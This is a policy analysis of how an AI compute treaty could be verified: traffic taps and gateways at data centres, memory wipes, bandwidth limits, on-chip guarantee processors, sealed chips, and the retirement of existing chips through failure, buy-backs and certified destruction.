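Recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre is cheap because there is little of it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips answering customers' requests would send about 600 gigabits a second. Equipment for 100 times as much traffic would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The operator would also need disks for its records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that storing a year's traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, on the deliberately wasteful assumption that the operator stores every token in a separate 200-byte message.

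Similar equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to record and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic on links of 100 gigabits a second. Both rely on one trusted owner, but the treaty version has to work between two rivals.

Cankaya and colleagues tested their design only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. Their example of 100,000 chips would need 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as fast. They expect specialised hardware to close this gap. The British engineering company Amodo Design is now testing whether splitters work on the fastest optical links.

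#### Training inside the building

The gateway is better at stopping an operator from taking a secret model out than from training one inside. Most of the data sent during training passes between chips and never leaves the building, so the operator could train a banned model on chips it had declared idle. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, so the operator could disguise training data as customers' requests.

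To catch such a run, inspectors would need to record traffic inside the data centre as well. Cankaya estimates the following costs.

| Cables | What the traffic reveals | Share of the data centre's cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside | Requests, answers and files | 0.01% or less | Hidden messages in answers |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, and models loaded or saved | 0.3–0.5% | Splitters may weaken the signal too much |
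| Optical links between groups of chips | Intermediate results of training | 0.2–1.5% | So much traffic that inspectors can only sample it |
| Copper links inside a rack | Calculations shared by chips in the same rack | No estimate | Needs the help of the hardware maker |

Copper links leave a serious gap in monitoring under a strict threshold. Inspectors cannot split an electrical signal as they can split light, and Cankaya expects a workable method for copper to take at least a year to be ready for manufacturing. Under the assumptions in MIRI's example, a copper-connected rack of 72 Blackwell chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 64 days without sending training traffic out of the rack. Google's pods, which can contain more than 9,000 chips, pose a similar problem on a larger scale if inspectors record only the links between pods.

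Regular memory wipes could interrupt such a run. The verifier would fill a machine's memory and disks with random data, then require the machine to return randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. A machine that had kept a half-trained model would not have room for all the random data. Fetching a missing piece from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from local memory.

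Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks several hours. Monthly wipes would limit the Blackwell rack to about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP between wipes, unless the operator could save the model elsewhere and reload it. Amodo Design has run a first experiment with memory wipes, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a verifier can reliably tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

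The number of checks needed again depends on the threshold. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a violator would need 10% of the computing capacity to reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but only 0.1% to reach 10^24 in the same time. By the sampling formula used for chip registers, inspectors would need 29 random checks of the declared work to have a 95% chance of finding a false declaration if 10% of the work were falsely declared. They would need about 3,000 if the share were 0.1%. These checks would not cover chips declared idle, so inspectors would also need power meters or memory wipes.

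### Limiting bandwidth between servers

Inspectors could also divide a data centre into groups of servers and replace the cables and switches between groups with slower ones, leaving the fast links within each group in place. Each group could still run finished models for customers, but training across many groups would be slower. The verifier would need to inspect and guard the connections but would not have to trust the chips.

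Ansari thinks limits in external equipment are achievable in the near term, but considers limits built into the chips speculative. One proposal, which grew out of a US government consultation on export rules, would limit communication with chips outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

Better training methods have weakened the case for a bandwidth limit of one gigabyte a second. That is 8 gigabits a second, which is faster than the links Google used to train one model across four regions. A stricter limit would slow a violator more, but might also disrupt legitimate work. Ansari found no study of which limit would stop large training runs while allowing ordinary scientific computing.

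Completely cutting groups of chips off from each other would not be enough to enforce a strict training threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, because a common arrangement of 256 H100s could reach it in 45 days by itself. That group would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so bandwidth limits could help enforce a threshold that high if the groups stayed small.

### Guarantee processors fitted to chips

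The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a second processor between an AI chip and the rest of the computer. As Ansari describes the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, this guarantee processor would have access to all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It could count FLOP, enforce a limit and produce signed records for a verifier. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors, and if somebody opened it, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

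Because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, engineers could in principle add it to hardware already in service. They would have to remove each chip or circuit board from its server, install the processor and enclosure, test them and put everything back. If this took one hour of work per chip, refitting 10 million chips would take about 5,000 person-years. A single gateway on the cables could cover thousands of chips.

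Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect that achieving high physical security could take several years. There is no working prototype, and published studies have not established how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. Both governments would also have to trust the processor, a requirement that Cankaya's design avoids. Petrie and colleagues recommend designs that anyone can examine, but publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it.

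In a related proposal, Petrie would build thousands of small off-switches into each new AI chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand would occupy less than 1% of a chip like the H100. Manufacturers would have to include the switches in the design from the start, so the proposal is of no use for existing chips.

### Switching chips off under seal

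The simplest restriction is to switch the chips off. After testing that the chips were genuine, inspectors would disconnect the servers from power and the network, lock them in a room or storage container and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened it. They would return to check the seals, and could install cameras to monitor the site between visits.

A seal lets inspectors see afterwards that somebody broke it but does not prevent an owner from using the chips, so inspectors have to return before the owner could finish a prohibited run. A hundred sealed H100s would need 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a visit every three months would be enough. A thousand would need 12 days, so inspectors would have to come at least weekly or rely on cameras. Ten thousand would need little more than a day, and even an immediate alarm would leave other governments hardly any time to respond.

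The main cost of switching off chips is lost income. Cankaya illustrates the cost of a network failure with 256 H100s that earn $100,000 a day by answering customers' requests, or about $390 per chip. At that rate, switching off 100,000 chips would cost $39 million a day. Few chips would earn this much all the time, but owners of busy data centres would still prefer monitoring to a shutdown. Seals are better suited to old or surplus chips, and could keep others out of use until monitoring equipment arrived.

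### How long development would take

Much of the apparent disagreement about how long on-chip mechanisms will take comes from one study. In that January 2024 CNAS study, Onni Aarne and two co-authors estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites Aarne and colleagues for the same estimate and for another four years until enough chips have the new features. MIRI's draft treaty cites the study for a development time of two to five years, which is longer than the range in the study's summary.

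Ansari's two figures add up to between five and a half and eight years. If companies started at the end of 2026, the new features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Deployment might take less than the estimated four years, because makers have been selling new chips so quickly. That would reduce the share of old chips, but each old chip would still lack the features.

Equipment can be added to data centres without waiting for new chips. MIRI's researchers think such retrofits could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. In 2025, Harack and colleagues expected a complete system that could check the work inside data centres to take roughly five years.

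The newer work makes the shorter estimate more plausible for recording traffic at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, with comparatively little spent on parts. They do not say when states could rely on such a device. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months, but presents this as a design requirement, not a forecast.

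To complete the system, engineers would still have to build the gateway in hardware, make the repeated calculations exact and fast enough, and find a way to install and power the sealed room securely. Experts from both sides would then have to try to defeat the system. Having gateways at large data centres within one to two years seems possible, but that timeline seems optimistic for a system that could detect a secret run of 10^24 FLOP inside a single rack.

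## Retiring existing chips

An AI chip's useful life can end when it stops working, when it becomes economically obsolete because newer chips do the same work so cheaply that running it is no longer profitable, or when it can no longer help its owner violate a training limit. Economic obsolescence usually comes first, and it is what companies and investors watch. A verifier has to track a chip until it has failed beyond repair or is no longer useful to a violator, which can take much longer.

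### How quickly chips fail

*SSH-Net* (2026), a study of how to predict chip failures, covers 19,319 graphics processors from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. For 1,127 of them the first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the machine, and for 3,093 it was a memory error that the hardware could not correct. Together these make up 22% of the processors over almost seven years, or about 3.5% a year at a constant rate. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), both kinds of failure were typical signs of faulty resistors on the circuit board, and technicians often had to replace the processor.

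Public data on newer chips mostly count interruptions, not permanent chip failures. In Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 interruptions and the chips' memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics. If each of these 220 had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts all 419 interruptions and calculates one per 50,000 hours of running a chip, or about six years. This doesn't measure chip lifespan, because the count includes network faults and probably many chips that worked again after a restart.

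Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found many such temporary faults in 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 chips. The weakest part was a small control processor, and a fault there meant restarting the whole server. One restart took 23 hours, but the server then went back into service.

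Old chips can be quite reliable. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, the Nvidia generation before the A100, for a year. They replaced eight parts, only one of them an AI chip. But they had tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones, and even with a failure rate of 3% a year, only one of the 128 chips could have failed. The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use their chips intensively for five to six years and then for several more years in lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

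An assumed loss of 5% a year lies between Titan's rate and the upper limit for Meta's H100s. A chip switched off in a warehouse may last longer because it isn't exposed to the heat and load of daily use.

### When chips stop paying

Companies spread the cost of their chips over an assumed lifetime, and investors disagree about how long that lifetime should be. According to Fortune (2025), Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, accuses big technology companies of overstating it, and so understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears overstated. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the useful life at one to three years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that it is significantly longer.

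The main argument that chips will have short lives is that a data centre has a limited power supply, so its owner can earn more by replacing old chips with efficient new ones. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that the rent for an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, and concludes that such prices barely cover running costs. That seems too pessimistic, because a used H100 still cost about $18,500 in March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. Owners can also move older chips to less demanding work, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out.

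Obsolescence makes matters worse for a training limit because it puts working chips on the market at low prices. Cao and colleagues found that the price of a V100 had fallen from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 in March 2026. The price of the smaller version of the A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. A thousand of these A100s would cost $1.9 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 74 days.

Old chips use more electricity for the same work, but the extra cost would hardly deter a state. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s would use about $33,000 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. In the worst case Cao and colleagues studied, V100s caused about 40 times the carbon emissions of current chips for the same output, mostly through their power use. Forty times the electricity would still cost only $1.3 million.

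### How many chips remain

If a constant share of chips fails each year, the number left after t years is:

working chips = chips at the start × (1 − yearly loss)^t

At a loss of 5% a year, 100,000 chips leave about 77,000 after five years.

| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | One failure among 128 used V100s | 96,000 | 92,000 |
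| 3.5% | Titan | 84,000 | 70,000 |
| 5% | Assumption | 77,000 | 60,000 |
| 9% | Upper limit for Meta's H100s | 62,000 | 39,000 |

The formula is probably too optimistic about survival over long periods, since machines tend to fail more often as they age.

The same chips make up a rapidly shrinking part of the world's computing capacity. If total capacity grows by a factor g each year, then after t years:

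share of capacity from the original chips ≤ g^−t

The share is even lower once some of the chips have failed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The table uses this factor as g and shows a stock of 100,000 hidden H100s that loses 5% a year.

| Years | Most that all the original chips can contribute to world capacity | Hidden H100s still working | Time they need for 10^26 FLOP |
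|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100,000 | 11.6 days |
| 1 | 40% | 95,000 | 12.2 days |
| 2 | 16% | 90,000 | 12.8 days |
| 3 | 6.4% | 86,000 | 13.5 days |
| 5 | 1% | 77,000 | 15 days |

After five years, the original chips provide at most 1% of the world's computing capacity, but a prohibited training run on the hidden ones takes only three and a half days longer.

Epoch AI's figure measures sales, and the total stock grows a little more slowly than sales at first. Half of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so with sales growing at this rate, the total would rise 2.2-fold in the first year and the ceiling after five years would be 1.2%. Sales growth may not stay this fast. It was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant.

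### Whether waiting is enough

Waiting for existing chips to become insignificant costs nothing and requires nobody to give up a chip. It could work for an agreement that aims only to supervise the most capable models. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would have been 0.5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. After five years of growth at the current rate, it would be about 0.004%, far too little to compete with lawful developers.

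A fixed FLOP threshold, however, does not change when new chips come out. A violator with 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under two years until only about 1,600 of the chips still worked. That would take 36 years if 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, and 19 years if 9% did. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful.

An agreement could also keep old chips competitive for longer. MIRI's draft treaty would let its Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows a modest expansion. If total capacity grew by only 10% a year, the original chips could still provide up to 62% of it after five years, or 48% if 5% of them failed each year. Owners would also have less reason to replace their chips if new ones improved more slowly. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown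 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy seven times as much performance after five years. At the 6% a year that Rahman assumes under a treaty, it would buy only a third more.

Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for trade in chipmaking equipment than for trade in chips because they describe the life cycle of AI chips as typically only a few years. That is how long companies want their chips, but the evidence from Titan, Jean Zay and the second-hand V100s suggests that the chips themselves last much longer. Their draft may therefore underestimate the lasting effect of a chip sale.

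A hidden cluster becomes harder to run as it ages. At the rate Cao and colleagues experienced, 10,000 chips would need about 600 replacement parts a year, and each purchase could leave a trace. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% spare capacity to keep running through failures. Epoch AI puts the need below 1%, but assumes that technicians get broken servers running again within days. A secret site without regular deliveries would probably need closer to 5–20%. Its owner could stockpile parts before the agreement began, or take them from other chips, which would shrink the cluster faster. These difficulties build up over years, while a violator with thousands of chips needs only weeks or months for a prohibited training run.

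### Buying chips back or exchanging them

Governments could instead take chips out of use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned all existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement lets the chips remain so that people can keep using today's models, and they accept that a state could then break out much faster.

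In a buy-back, the government pays owners to surrender chips for destruction. At March 2026 prices, the roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia probably sold in 2022 would cost $1.7 billion. The 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 would cost about $74 billion, if an H200 cost no more than a used H100. Such a large purchase would drive up prices, but Princeton CITP argues that there are too few buyers for old chips, which would weaken the owners' bargaining position.

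A buy-back is also open to fraud. An owner could sell the government dummies or worn-out chips and keep the good ones, so inspectors would have to test each chip before the government paid for it. Smugglers might also bring in chips from countries that offered less. Buying those chips would cost the government money but would still remove them from circulation.

In an exchange, owners would hand over old chips and receive new ones with governance hardware. They would keep their computing capacity, and inspectors would gain chips they could monitor. The exchange should match computing capacity, not the number of chips, since a Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Owners would have to hand over the old chips before switching on the new ones, or their capacity would temporarily double.

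Suitable replacements do not exist yet and could take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, according to estimates by CNAS and Ansari. Waiting would make an exchange cheaper. After four years, the same capacity would cost about a fifth as much as it does now at the recent rate of improvement, or about four fifths as much at Rahman's slower rate.

### Destruction and certificates

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, so nobody can explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it. States may destroy chips only under supervision and by methods the technical body has approved.

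The rule also makes sense because some broken chips can be repaired. Titan's processors often failed because of resistors on the circuit board, so the silicon may still have worked. Replacing the resistors could have repaired some of them.

Broken chips are harder to check than working ones, because a dead chip cannot run the timing test. An owner could present a scrapped A100 or a fake as a broken H100, collect the certificate and keep the real chip. Inspectors could open a random sample of the broken chips and examine the silicon. They could also require owners to report failures immediately, so that they could check each claim against the chip's last test results and footage from the data centre's cameras.

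If 5% of the world's roughly 13.7 million AI chips failed each year, the technical body would have to certify almost 1,900 failed chips a day. This would require several large destruction sites, or shredders that inspectors could take to data centres. At ten minutes of work per chip, destroying the entire stock would take about 1,100 person-years and cost roughly $110 million at $100,000 per person-year. Nearly all the cost of retirement would therefore be compensation for the owners.

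States could agree in advance on a list of serial numbers, much as the Washington Naval Treaty included a table of the ships that each navy had to scrap. Inspectors could then compare each certificate with the list, and any chip without a certificate would remain on the register.

The draft also forbids owners from salvaging or reselling components without permission. Memory is the main concern, because a state with stored dies but too little memory could try to recover it from scrapped chips. It is uncertain how much memory would survive removal, but destroying it along with the die would prevent its reuse. Ordinary server parts matter much less. Cao and colleagues built their cluster entirely from used components, including motherboards and processors. A ban on reusing these would raise costs for lawful users without removing any AI chips.

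### Which chips to retire first

Old chips cost the least to retire, both per chip and per unit of capacity removed, and their records are often the worst. An A100 costs $1,900 and has about a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so retiring A100s costs about $5,700 per H100-equivalent, compared with $18,500 for a used H100. But the 900,000 A100s are only about 1.5% of the world's capacity, so destroying them would do little to stop a state that left the agreement and used its newest data centres.

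The newest clusters are the most dangerous in a breakout, but they earn the most money and are the easiest to monitor. Governments could start by retiring broken and surplus chips, along with small clusters that are expensive to guard. They could then retire H100s as chips with governance hardware became available. The small clusters matter most under a ban at 10^24 FLOP. If the ban were at 10^26 FLOP, governments could leave them until later and concentrate on idle stocks of thousands of chips.

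The United States and China would also have to agree on how much computing capacity each would retire. If each gave up a million H100-equivalents, the five largest American owners would keep 93% of their capacity, while Chinese companies would keep about 10% of theirs. If each retired the same percentage, the ratio between them would not change, so the United States would keep its lead.

### Lessons from destroying chemical weapons

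The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, set its destruction deadlines as percentages. It required states to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them by April 2007. It allowed extensions until April 2012. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, finished in September 2017. The United States, with about 28,000 tonnes, finished in July 2023, more than 16 years after the original deadline.

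Much of the delay came from the danger of destroying chemical weapons. The United States had to build special plants, and people living near several of them opposed incineration. Russia was short of money and depended partly on foreign aid. Chips are not poisonous, and a shredder is much simpler than a chemical plant, so destroying them should go faster. But both governments wanted to be rid of their chemical weapons, which were old and of little military use, while owners of AI chips would lose income and so have more reason to delay.

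Inspectors could limit the harm from delays by disabling chips before destroying them. MIRI's draft allows permanent disabling as an alternative to destruction. If inspectors disabled the chips on the day they collected them, a backlog at the shredder would not leave thousands of usable chips in storage.

Members of the convention also had to give up their means of making new weapons. They declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to Scher and colleagues. MIRI's draft would keep chip factories running under supervision, so retiring old chips would reduce the world's total only if the Executive Council also limited production.
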